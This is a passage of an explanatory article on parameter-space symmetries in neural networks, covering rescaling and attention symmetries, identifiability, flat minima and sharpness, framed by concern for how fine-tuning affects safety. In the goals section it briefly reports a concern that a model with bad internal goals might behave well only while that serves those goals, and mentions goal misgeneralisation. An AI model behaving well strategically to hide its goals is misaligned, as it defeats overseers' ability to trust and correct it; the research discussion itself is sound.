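# Parameter-space symmetries of neural networks and what they imply about training and fine-tuning

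## Background: weights, gradient training and fine-tuning

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function. A parameter-space symmetry is a reversible change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. For example, the network f(x) = u·v·x has two weights, u and v. It returns its input unchanged at both (u, v) = (1, 1) and (u, v) = (10, 0.1), because u·v = 1 in each case.

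The two settings produce the same outputs, but they respond differently to further training. Suppose a developer wants the network to double its input, and gives both copies one training step on the same example with the same step-size setting. The copy that began at (1, 1) now multiplies its input by about 1.02, while the copy that began at (10, 0.1) multiplies it by about 2.00, which is very close to the target.

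Networks of practical size show the same effect. In *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, Tanaka and Kunin (2021) trained two copies of VGG11, an image-recognition network, on small photographs. One copy had the usual starting weights. In the other, they had multiplied the filters' weights by a constant. A filter is a small group of weights that scans an image for a pattern. In this network, a normalisation step after each filter divides the filter's output by the output's spread, so the constant cancels and both copies initially compute the same function. They therefore began with the same error, but their errors fell along different curves during training.

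### Layers, activations and attention

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of interconnected nodes, or "neurons", with a weight for the strength of each connection. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

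Without the activation, a single layer could compute the same function as a stack of layers. Theorists still study these "linear networks" because the algebra is tractable and the training is far from trivial. The two-weight network is the smallest of them. It multiplies the input by v to get the value of its one hidden neuron, then multiplies that value by u to get the output.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that adds a mechanism called attention. For each word or word fragment, the network uses three tables of weights to compute a query, a key and a value. The better one word's query matches another word's key, the more of the second word's value the first word receives. The query and key weights affect the match only through their product, much as u and v do.

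Each complete setting of a network's weights is a point in its parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. The two-weight network's parameter space is a plane, with u along one axis and v along the other, while a language model with billions of weights has a parameter space with billions of dimensions. In the plane, the points that give f(x) = x are those with u·v = 1. They form a hyperbola that extends to infinity in both directions and includes (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (1000, 0.001).

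### Loss, gradient and gradient flow

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For each example in the training data, a formula compares the network's output with the desired output and returns a number, and the loss is the average of those numbers. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, write it as

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)],

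where θ stands for the whole list of weights and ℓᵢ for the error on example i. The data stay fixed during this calculation and the weights vary, so the loss is a function on parameter space. People often speak of it as a landscape, with the loss as the height above each point.

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of ordinary derivatives with one entry per weight. Each entry measures how fast the loss rises when that weight increases a little and the others stay put. Taken together the entries point in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent goes the other way, one step at a time:

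new θ = old θ − η · ∇L(old θ).

The number η is the learning rate, which the developer chooses.

The doubling task shows the rule at work. Take one example with input 1 and desired output 2, and let the loss be half the squared error, L = ½(u·v − 2)². The derivative with respect to u is (u·v − 2)·v, and the derivative with respect to v is (u·v − 2)·u. Both copies start with u·v = 1, so the factor in brackets is −1 for each. What differs is the factor outside. With η = 0.01, one step gives:

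| Start (u, v) | Output before | Gradient | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | (1.01, 1.01) | 1.0201 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (−0.1, −10) | (10.001, 0.2) | 2.0002 |

In the lopsided copy, v is multiplied by 10. A small change in v therefore changes the output a lot, so the derivative with respect to v is large and gradient descent changes v a lot. The loss depends only on the product u·v, but the gradient depends on u and v separately. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that in networks generally, two parameter settings related by a symmetry have the same loss but may have different gradients, so training may take different paths from them.

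Steps of finite size are awkward to analyse. Theorists often let the learning rate shrink toward zero while the number of steps grows, and the zigzag of separate steps becomes a smooth curve. This idealised process is gradient flow, and its equation is

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

The weights move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, at a speed equal to the steepness of the slope. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that if the loss is smooth enough and has a lower bound, each starting point has exactly one such path, and it continues for all time. Their smoothness condition covers several standard activations but not the ReLU, which has a corner at zero, so arguments about ReLU networks need extra care.

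Gradient flow is a substantial simplification of training. A post by the Stanford AI Lab lists what gradient flow omits: the finite learning rate, the estimation of each gradient from a small random batch of examples, momentum (which carries part of earlier steps into the next one), and weight decay (which steadily shrinks all weights toward zero). A claim about gradient flow applies to an actual trained model only if it still holds with these additions.

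### Pretraining, fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns from billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge of language and the world but lacks much of the behaviour that users expect from an assistant.

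Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, either to suit a model to a task or to make it more useful in general. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. In supervised fine-tuning, the data contain the desired outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human ratings. Safety fine-tuning uses the same process to train a pretrained model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as the developer intends.

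Each of these later stages starts at the point in parameter space where the previous stage stopped, and continues with similar steps. The two-weight example therefore illustrates a practical concern. The next round of training depends on the model's particular weight setting, but testing the model's outputs can establish, at best, which function it computes, not which of the many weight settings for that function the developer has.

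### Weights, functions and goals

Discussions of what training "preserves" easily run together three different things.

A network's weights are a point in parameter space. Its function maps each possible input to an output, and many points share the same function. A goal is harder to define, but here it means a pattern in what the function does across situations. A system has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps predict its behaviour, including when circumstances change.

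This definition follows *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so is useful for prediction. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. One step to the left reveals little. But if the mouse goes to whichever side the cheese is on, the hypothesis that it is after the cheese predicts its moves well. The score is how much better this hypothesis predicts the moves than a coin toss would, on a logarithmic scale. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

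The definition is a contested choice. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. The mouse would make the same moves whether it wanted this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer has to choose the list of candidate goals before measuring anything. Rajcic and Søgaard find related problems with the main alternative, which looks for goals in a model's internal states.

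Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, agree that no established method exists, and give an example of the difficulty. They had a language model steer through grid mazes to a target square. Rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if the target explained its moves. But when they left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, though it still reached the target in nearly all of them. The behaviour alone is hardly enough to tell whether the key was a weak second goal or a distraction. Arghal and colleagues also raise a safety concern: a system with bad internal goals might behave well for as long as good behaviour serves those goals. They conclude that researchers need to examine a model's internals as well as its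 behaviour.

The behavioural definition is useful for studying symmetries because it ties goals to the function a network computes rather than to its weights. Two weight settings that compute the same function behave identically in every situation, so they have the same goals. The definition covers behaviour on all inputs, and the training data sample only some of them. A model can therefore match its developer's intention on all the training data and depart from it elsewhere, a failure that Bengio and colleagues list as goal misgeneralisation.

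### Noether's theorem and the hope it raised

The idea that symmetries might govern training comes from physics. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, for a broad class of physical systems, every continuous symmetry of the laws of motion comes with a conserved quantity, a number that stays constant as the system moves. A symmetry is continuous if the change it describes can be made as small as one likes, which is true of rotations but not reflections. If the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved. If they are the same in all places, momentum is conserved, and if they are the same in all directions, angular momentum is. Physicists can therefore learn something about a system's motion without solving its equations.

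Training also resembles motion, with the weights as the position of a particle moving downhill and the loss as the height of the ground. Each symmetry of the loss may therefore correspond to some combination of weights that training must preserve, whatever the data. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) pursued this idea in *Noether*, and the Stanford AI Lab post described the link between symmetry and training as "strikingly similar to Noether's theorem". The post presented the work as part of a larger goal of finding laws of learning that would help engineers as the laws of physics have.

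Głuch and Urbanke wanted such laws for a more specific reason. Along the curve u·v = 1, one weight can grow without limit while the other shrinks toward zero, and the function never changes. Such extreme weights make training hard to carry out and theorems about it hard to prove. A conserved quantity could rule out this drift. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) gives further reasons to study conserved quantities, which narrow the path that training can take and help explain why the result depends on the starting weights and which of many possible solutions training reaches.

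The analogy with Newton's mechanics is imperfect, however. In mechanics, a force changes a particle's velocity, so a particle on a slope picks up speed and can coast, whereas in gradient flow the slope sets the velocity directly, and the motion is closer to that of a ball sinking through syrup. Tanaka and Kunin identify this difference as the source of the mismatch between physicists' tools and neural-network training. Noether's theorem in its usual form also excludes systems that lose energy to friction, but training needs something like friction to settle. The theorem therefore does not carry over directly, and Nguyen and Montúfar call the true relationship "more nuanced" than earlier work suggested.

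That leaves the mathematical question of what stays fixed while a network trains, both under gradient flow and under the methods developers use in practice. It also leaves the practical question of whether anything that stays fixed matters for behaviour, since a combination of weights could stay constant and have no bearing on what a model does. The practical question is pressing for safety fine-tuning, because its effects can be fragile. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), even fine-tuning on entirely benign tasks can degrade a language model's safety. A developer would like to know beforehand which behaviours the next round of training will leave unchanged.

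## Changes to the weights that leave the function the same

Finding out what training keeps fixed starts with finding a network's symmetries. For the two-weight network they are simple. Take any number g other than zero, divide u by g and multiply v by g:

(u, v) → (u/g, g·v).

The output stays the same because (u/g)·(g·v)·x = u·v·x. With g = 0.1, this change takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1).

Changes of this kind form a group. A change by g followed by a change by h equals a single change by g·h, a change by 1 does nothing, and a change by 1/g undoes a change by g. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues define a symmetry of a network as a group action on parameter space that leaves the output unchanged on every input. In a group action, each element of the group transforms the weights, and these transformations combine by the same rules as the elements.

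The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the symmetry can reach from it. The orbit of (1, 1) is the hyperbola u·v = 1. Positive values of g move the point along one branch of the curve, and negative values move it to the other branch, which contains (−1, −1). The product u·v is constant on each orbit, so it is an invariant. Because g can be arbitrarily close to 1, the point can move along its branch in arbitrarily small steps without changing the loss. The orbit is one-dimensional, so it gives the loss one flat direction at each point on the orbit. Larger networks have orbits with many dimensions.

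### What a change can leave the same

Some changes to the weights preserve the loss but not the function. The survey gives an example from self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data. The network multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the loss depends only on the inner products between outputs, which measure how similar the outputs are. Changing W so that all the outputs rotate together changes the function but leaves the inner products, and therefore the loss, the same.

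In ordinary supervised training, a change to the weights that preserves the loss on every possible dataset usually preserves the function too. Nguyen and Montúfar prove this for continuous changes, provided that for any two different outputs some label gives them different losses. Squared error meets this condition because an output has zero loss only when it equals the label.

Requiring the loss to stay the same on every possible dataset is strict, since a developer has only one. A data-dependent symmetry keeps the loss the same on the data in use but may change it on other data. Suppose a network computes w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Changing w₂ then has no effect on the training loss, but it changes the output whenever x₂ is not zero.

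Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, constructed a much larger family of weight changes for networks with one hidden layer. They multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix, which changes the hidden activations on a chosen input. They then adjust the second layer by a rotation and a rescaling that turn the new activations back into the old ones. The output on the chosen input stays exactly the same, but the output on other inputs generally changes. The method works for almost any activation function.

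Discrete symmetries preserve the function everywhere but change the weights in separate jumps. The standard example is swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights. This leaves the function the same because the next layer sums the neurons' contributions, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. If its activation is tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of any neuron also preserves the function, which brings the number of equivalent settings to about 3.7 billion. These settings are isolated from one another, so they create no flat directions.

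### Continuous symmetries of common layers

A change to one layer's weights is a symmetry if the next operation cancels it, or passes it on to a later layer that can cancel it. The softmax function is an example of the first case. It turns a list of scores into probabilities, as in the last step of a language model:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)], with zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ.

Here wᵢ is the row of weights for option i. Adding the same vector c to every row raises each score by c·x, which multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c·x), and this factor cancels. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues call this a translation symmetry in *Neural Mechanics* (2020). It gives one flat direction for each input to the layer, and adding a constant to all the biases bᵢ gives one more.

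Batch normalisation also cancels a change directly. For a neuron with value z = w·x + b, it subtracts the mean of z over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiply w and b by a positive number α, and the result is

(α·z − α·mean) / (α·deviation) = (z − mean) / deviation.

Tanaka and Kunin used this symmetry when they rescaled the filters of their image-recognition network. It gives one flat direction per neuron. A negative α would change the sign of the output, because the standard deviation is never negative. According to the survey, other normalisation layers often have similar scaling symmetries.

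The ReLU, by contrast, passes a change on. A hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a contributes a·ReLU(w·x + b). Multiply w and b by a positive α and divide a by α:

(a/α)·ReLU(α·(w·x + b)) = (a/α)·α·ReLU(w·x + b) = a·ReLU(w·x + b).

Multiplying a number by a positive factor before or after the ReLU gives the same result, because a positive number is scaled either way and a negative number becomes zero either way. A hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias can therefore be multiplied by a positive factor, and its outgoing weights divided by it, without changing the function. Each neuron has its own factor, so a layer of h neurons has h flat directions, along which the weights can move while the function stays the same. Smooth activations generally lack this property. However, many language models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which multiplies an activated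 value by a second value that has no activation applied to it. The rescaling still works between the weights that produce this second value and the outgoing weights.

With no activation at all, far more changes pass through. A two-layer linear network computes W₂·W₁·x, and any invertible matrix A can go between the layers:

(W₂, W₁) → (W₂·A⁻¹, A·W₁), since W₂·A⁻¹·A·W₁ = W₂·W₁.

The two-weight network has a single hidden neuron, so A is just the number g. With h hidden neurons, A has h² entries, and Zhao, Walters and colleagues show that a typical orbit has h² dimensions unless h exceeds both the number of inputs and the number of outputs. If h exceeds both, some choices of A besides the identity leave the weights unchanged, so the orbit has fewer dimensions. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs typically has an orbit of 8 dimensions instead of 9. Low-rank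 adapters, which are products of two thin matrices added to a frozen model during fine-tuning, have the same symmetry.

### Attention

An attention layer contains two such linear pairs in each of its heads, the units that run the attention mechanism in parallel. Write each token (a word or word fragment) as a row of numbers. The query weights W_Q and the key weights W_K each turn that row into a shorter one, whose length is the head size, say 128. The score between tokens x and y is x·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·yᵀ, where ᵀ exchanges a matrix's rows and columns. For any invertible matrix A with 128 rows and columns, make the replacement

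W_Q → W_Q·A, W_K → W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ.

Replacing W_Q with W_Q·A and W_K with W_K·(A⁻¹)ᵀ, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves every attention score the same because W_Q·A·A⁻¹·W_Kᵀ = W_Q·W_Kᵀ. The value weights W_V and output weights W_O also affect the result only through their product, W_V·W_Oᵀ, so a second invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them. Each invertible matrix has 128² = 16,384 freely adjustable entries, which gives each pair of weight matrices 16,384 flat dimensions. Swapping whole heads also leaves the function the same, and this is a discrete symmetry like swapping neurons.

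Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of key weights and one set of value weights. For a group with query matrices Q₁, …, Qₖ, output matrices O₁, …, Oₖ and shared matrices K and V, Nguyen and Montúfar give the symmetry as

Qᵢ → Qᵢ·S, K → K·(S⁻¹)ᵀ, V → V·T, Oᵢ → Oᵢ·(T⁻¹)ᵀ.

All heads in the group must use the same S because they share K, and the same T because they share V. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, starting from a given weight setting, these changes produce every nearby setting with the same function. Their proof requires that every matrix has full rank, which here means that none of its columns is a linear combination of the others, and that no two heads in the layer have the same product Qᵢ·Kᵀ. Two heads with the same product would attend to exactly the same tokens, so moving part of one head's value-output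 product to the other would leave their sum unchanged.

Sharing keys and values between attention heads reduces the redundancy. A layer with 32 heads of size 128 has 1,048,576 of these flat dimensions if each head has its own keys and values, and 262,144 if the heads share them in eight groups.

These counts assume that the query and key weights are multiplied together directly. In many language models, rotary position encoding (RoPE) puts a rotation between them to give attention information about word order. RoPE splits the 128 query and key coordinates into 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The score becomes x·W_Q·R·W_Kᵀ·yᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. The change by A replaces R with A·R·A⁻¹, which equals R only if A·R = R·A.

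This equation has to hold at every distance, and the pairs turn at different rates, so A cannot mix one pair with another. Within a pair, A can only rotate and rescale, taking (p, q) to (a·p − b·q, b·p + a·q), where a and b are not both zero. Two free numbers for each of the 64 pairs give 128 flat dimensions, compared with 16,384 when A can be any invertible matrix.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that a single attention layer with typical weights has no symmetries beyond this restricted group, invertible changes to the value-output pair, and the reordering of heads. The value-output pair keeps its 16,384 dimensions because rotary encoding applies no rotation between its two matrices. Rotary encoding therefore cuts the total for an ordinary head roughly in half, from 32,768 to 16,512. The older sinusoidal encoding adds a position signal to the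 tokens before they enter the layer, so it doesn't change the count.

Tran and colleagues also measured how much these symmetries affect comparisons between trained networks. They took six-layer image and text models, reset the first attention layer and retrained only that layer from different random starts. The loss rose along the straight line in parameter space between one result and another. After they reordered the heads to match, 62% to 91% of the rise remained. After they also matched the matrices inside each head, only about 7% to 12% remained. Much of the apparent distance between the retrained layers therefore came from weights expressing similar functions in different ways. When they retrained entire models on large datasets, the rise persisted even after matching. Either those models differed by more than symmetry, or the search missed the best match.

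Another symmetry involves the whole transformer. In models that normalise a vector by dividing it by its root-mean-square size, one can rotate the vectors that carry information from layer to layer and undo the rotation wherever a weight matrix takes them as input. Rotation doesn't change a vector's size, so it doesn't interfere with the normalisation. Tran and colleagues credit this symmetry to Theus and colleagues, who described it in 2025.

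### Symmetries that exist only in some places

All the changes above work at every weight setting. ReLU networks also have others, called hidden symmetries, that exist only in parts of parameter space.

The simplest such changes involve dead neurons, which output zero on every input. A dead neuron's outgoing weights can take any values, and its incoming weights can change as long as the neuron stays dead. Dead neurons arise easily beyond the first hidden layer, where the inputs come from earlier ReLUs and are never negative. A neuron there with only negative weights and a negative bias always outputs zero. If a neuron is inactive on all the training data but can become active on some other input, changing its outgoing weights is only a data-dependent symmetry.

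The opposite case is a neuron whose weights and bias are all positive. Its sum z is never negative, so the ReLU does nothing and the neuron is linear. One can then raise its bias by t and lower the bias c of the next layer to compensate. With outgoing weight a,

a·(z + t) + (c − a·t) = a·z + c.

Always-active neurons in the same layer can also be mixed by any invertible matrix that keeps them all active, as in a linear network, without changing the function. Mixing four such neurons gives 16 dimensions of freedom, whereas rescaling each one separately gives four.

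*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes a subtler case, which needs two hidden layers. A ReLU neuron has a kink at the point where it switches on, and the next layer can hide that kink. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) is zero until x reaches 1 and then rises in a straight line. The inner neuron switches on at x = 0, but the outer one is still inactive there, so the output has no kink there. Shifting both biases gives ReLU(ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5), which is the same function. In general, the shift works for a first-layer neuron if every second-layer neuron gives it a positive weight, gives all other first-layer neurons zero or negative weights, and has a zero or negative bias.

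### How complete the list is

A network's weights are identifiable if its function determines them up to the known symmetries. Identifiability can fail even in the two-weight network. The settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) all compute f(x) = 0, but multiplying one weight by a nonzero g and dividing the other by g cannot turn any of them into another. For every other function this network can compute, the settings that compute it form a single orbit.

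For tanh networks, mathematicians largely settled the question in the early 1990s. Under known conditions, reordering neurons and flipping signs account for all the redundancy. ReLU networks took much longer. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, completes the list for a single hidden layer. Apart from the immediate redundancies, such as rescaling, reordering and neurons that have no effect, one class remains, and it comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan gives this pair of networks with two inputs:

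ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

The two networks compute the same function, even though every incoming weight and hidden bias has the opposite sign in the second. By the identity, the first minus the second is (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) + 4, which is zero. This works only when the weights are specially related, and Ramakrishnan shows that every weight setting has others arbitrarily close to it whose only symmetries are rescaling and reordering.

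For networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues fully characterize which typical weights are identifiable, provided the first hidden layer has at least two neurons and is no wider than the input. Such weights are unidentifiable exactly when the second hidden layer contains a dead neuron, contains an always-active neuron, or hides a first-layer kink. One can check all three conditions from the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. With ten neurons in each hidden layer, their bounds imply that between 99.0% and 99.5% of the volume of parameter space around the origin is identifiable. With two neurons in each, the range is 37.5% to 77%. Training does not choose weights uniformly at random, so these volume shares do not show how often trained networks have hidden symmetries.

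For deeper ReLU networks the results are less explicit. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, some region of parameter space has no hidden symmetries. The only directions that preserve the function there are the rescalings, one per hidden neuron. For example, a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output has 231 weights and biases, and in this region small changes to them can alter its function in 211 independent ways. Elsewhere in parameter space, Grillo and Montúfar find regions with extra continuous redundancy even though no neuron could be removed without changing the function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks that are not identifiable as a whole even though each pair of consecutive layers is, so examining only neighbouring layers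 can miss some of the redundancy.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, cover networks of all depths by translating each one into a formula of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Under a mild condition, two networks compute the same function on a bounded box of inputs exactly when the rules of that logic can rewrite one formula as the other. The rules even connect networks of different depths, such as ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). This result determines in principle whether two networks are equivalent, but it does not directly give the flat directions at a particular weight setting.

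For stacked attention layers, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) described the question as open in January. By October, *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) had answered it for stacks of pure softmax attention. Under mild conditions, the function determines each layer's query-key product and the combined effect of all the value maps, when these are expressed in the coordinates of the original input. The result does not cover the feed-forward layers and other components of a full transformer. Recovering these quantities from a finite number of observations can also be difficult. If one layer makes all the token vectors nearly equal, later attention scores have almost no effect on the output, or none if the vectors are exactly equal.

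## Flat directions in the loss, and which of them come from symmetry

A continuous symmetry keeps the loss constant on each orbit, whatever the training data. This constrains the loss's first derivatives at every point in parameter space and its second derivatives at every minimum.

### What a constant loss implies

In the two-weight network, the symmetry moves (u, v) to (u/g, g·v). As g increases from 1, the point starts to move in the direction

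X = (−u, v).

The rate at which the loss changes in this direction is the dot product of X and the gradient, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The loss does not change along the orbit, so

∇L · X = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the orbit. In the doubling task, for example, the gradient at (1, 1) was (−1, −1) and X is (−1, 1), so their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. At (10, 0.1) the gradient was (−0.1, −10) and X is (−10, 0.1), which again gives 1 − 1 = 0.

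*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) derives the same equation for any continuous symmetry. The equation holds at every weight setting, so each step of ordinary gradient descent is also perpendicular to the orbit at the point where the step begins. Derivations of conserved quantities under gradient flow start from this equation.

The restriction on second derivatives concerns the Hessian, H, which records how each entry of the gradient changes with each weight. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the sharpness. Differentiating ∇L · X = 0 gives

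H·X + Jᵀ·∇L = 0,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of X. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which leaves H·X = 0, so X is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. If a network has q independent symmetry directions at a minimum, its Hessian has at least q zero eigenvalues there. Yang and Ziyin suggest that this helps explain why the Hessians of large networks have so many eigenvalues near zero.

Away from a minimum, the curvature along X need not be zero. Suppose the desired output for input 1 is 1, and the weights are (1, 2). The loss is constant on the orbit, which is the curve u·v = 2. But a straight line in the direction X leaves this curve. At the point (1 − t, 2 + 2t) on the line, the product is 2 − 2t². As t moves away from 0, the product gets closer to 1 and the loss falls, so the curvature is negative.

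Discrete symmetries give a weaker result, which holds only at points that the symmetry leaves fixed. For example, swapping u and v preserves the product uv and leaves every point with u = v fixed. At these points, the two entries of the gradient must be equal, and so must the two diagonal entries of the Hessian.

### Sharpness across the orbit

For the same task, with input 1 and desired output 1, the loss is L = ½(u·v − 1)² and its minima are the points with u·v = 1. At any of them the Hessian is

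| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| u | v² | 1 |
| v | 1 | u² |

Its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, u² + v².

| Minimum (u, v) | Curvature along the orbit | Curvature across the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 100.01 |
| (1000, 0.001) | 0 | about 1,000,000 |

All three settings compute the same function. The symmetry guarantees that the loss is flat along the orbit, but the sharpness across it can be arbitrarily large. The sharpness has a lower limit because u² + v² is at least 2 when u·v = 1. The lowest sharpness on the orbit therefore depends only on the function and the data, while the sharpness at a particular point also depends on the relative sizes of u and v.

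### Flat minima and generalisation

This dependence created a problem for a popular explanation of why neural networks generalise, or perform well on data they were not trained on. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalise better. If the loss stays low over a wide region, a short, rough description of the weights is enough to specify a good network. A model with a short description has less room to store chance details of its training data.

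Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, applied the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to several common definitions of flatness. One definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this definition. The volume is infinite because rescaling can move a small low-loss box around the minimum along the orbit, producing infinitely many non-overlapping copies with at least the same volume.

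Definitions based on the Hessian fail in a different way. Multiplying a layer's weights by α divides the second derivatives within that layer by α², so a small enough α can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. If normalisation cancels the scale of a layer's weights, a large enough α can also make the sharpness arbitrarily small.

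Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. In the two-weight example, if that distance is 0.1, the loss can rise by only about 0.01 around (1, 1). Around (10, 0.1), the same distance reaches (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 0.5.

A rescaled network generalises exactly as well as the original because it computes the same function, so sharpness in these senses cannot by itself determine generalisation. Dinh and colleagues did not dispute that, among networks found by ordinary training, those in flatter minima tended to generalise better. This correlation could hold for such networks if ordinary training rarely produces weights scaled very unevenly between layers. But anyone who explains the correlation by flatness alone must also explain why the choice of coordinates should matter.

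One way to fix this is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. Kwon and colleagues proposed such a measure, adaptive sharpness, in 2021. If u becomes u·(1 + a) and v becomes v·(1 + b), the product becomes u·v·(1 + a)·(1 + b). The same relative changes therefore have the same effect at every point of the orbit, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally sharp by this measure.

Adaptive sharpness considers relative changes to single weights, so it does not account for the invertible matrices that can mix query and key coordinates in attention layers. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) suspected that this was why it had shown no clear relation to generalisation in transformers. They treated each orbit as a single point in a smaller space, called the quotient, and defined distances there that do not depend on which weight setting represents the orbit. Their measure,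 geodesic sharpness, is the largest rise in the loss within a given distance along the quotient's shortest paths. Approximating those paths to first order gives adaptive sharpness.

They then compared sharpness with the generalisation gap, the difference between error on test data and on training data. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive value means sharper networks tended to have larger gaps. The two values for geodesic sharpness come from two ways of defining distance.

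| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks, artificial data | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 image models fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

Correcting for symmetry strengthened the correlation in all three cases, but its sign changed from one task to another. Flatter language models generalised better, as the old hypothesis predicts, whereas sharper image models did. Da Silva and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they acknowledge that it limits the measure's use for prediction. On a new task, one would not know whether to prefer a flat minimum or a sharp one.

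### Flatness from the data and from the solution

Symmetry accounts for only some of a trained network's flat directions. When a network has more weights than training examples, the weight settings with the lowest loss usually form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. Zhao and colleagues cite this result, by Cooper, in their 2022 paper on flat minima.

If the earlier network with 231 weights and biases used tanh instead of ReLU and could fit 100 examples exactly, its zero-loss surface would typically have 131 dimensions. None of them would come from a symmetry that preserves the network's function. With ReLU, rescaling accounts for 20 of the 131. The directions that don't come from symmetry are flat because 100 examples cannot determine all 231 parameters, and moving along them generally changes the output on other inputs.

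More data would remove that kind of flatness. Some flat directions would remain even with unlimited data, however, because of the particular solution the network has learned. Consider a network with two hidden neurons and four weights:

f(x) = a·tanh(w·x) + b·tanh(c·x).

If the correct function is tanh(x) + tanh(3x), the network needs both neurons, and every small change to its weights makes it less accurate. The same architecture can fit tanh(x) with a = 1, w = 1 and b = 0, and then c can take any value. This second solution has a flat direction because it leaves a neuron unused, and so has fewer effective parameters.

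*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for networks with one hidden layer. Part of the apparent flatness comes from how the weights represent a function, not from the function itself, and a useful measure of a solution's simplicity should ignore that part.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides such a measure. It uses the population loss, which averages over all the data a task could produce, so it does not count directions that are flat only because there is too little training data.

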